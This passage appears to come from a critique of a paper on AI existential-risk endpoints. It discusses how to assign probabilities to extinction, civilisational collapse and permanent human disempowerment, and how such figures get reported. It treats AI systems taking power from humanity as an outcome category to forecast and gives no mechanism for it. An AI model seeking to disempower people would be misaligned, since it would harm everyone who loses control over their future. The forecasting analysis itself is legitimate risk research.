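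The paper gives no estimates, and one difficulty in supplying them is that the endpoints overlap, since dead people have also lost their influence. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to extinction, 3% to collapse and 12% to disempowerment. The chance of at least one is 20% if no two ever happen together, but only 12% if the first two always involve the third. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint doesn't help, because that assumes the endpoints are independent when they may have the same causes. The forecaster can avoid the problem by using mutually exclusive categories, such as "people survive, but without power", and adding their probabilities.

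It is harder to say where each category begins. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how to measure it or when it stops being meaningful. It acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, requires value judgements. Even its treatment of extinction assumes that no successors would carry on humanity's future. Reporting the categories separately therefore leaves fewer ethical judgements hidden in an estimate, but some remain.

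The three endpoints also don't cover everything that matters under the aligned-AI baseline. If people survive without power, the outcome counts as permanent disempowerment whether the AI builds a flourishing civilisation or wastes the universe. A reader who cares about that difference needs another category, and MacAskill's mediocre futures under human control need one more. Forecasters would have to estimate a probability for each added category with little evidence, and their answers may be inconsistent. For example, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his whole scenario a higher probability than their separate answers implied.

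A longer list is also harder to communicate. Journalists covering the AI Impacts surveys left out disempowerment even though it was in the same question as extinction, so they may well pick one figure from a list of four and call it the risk of doom.
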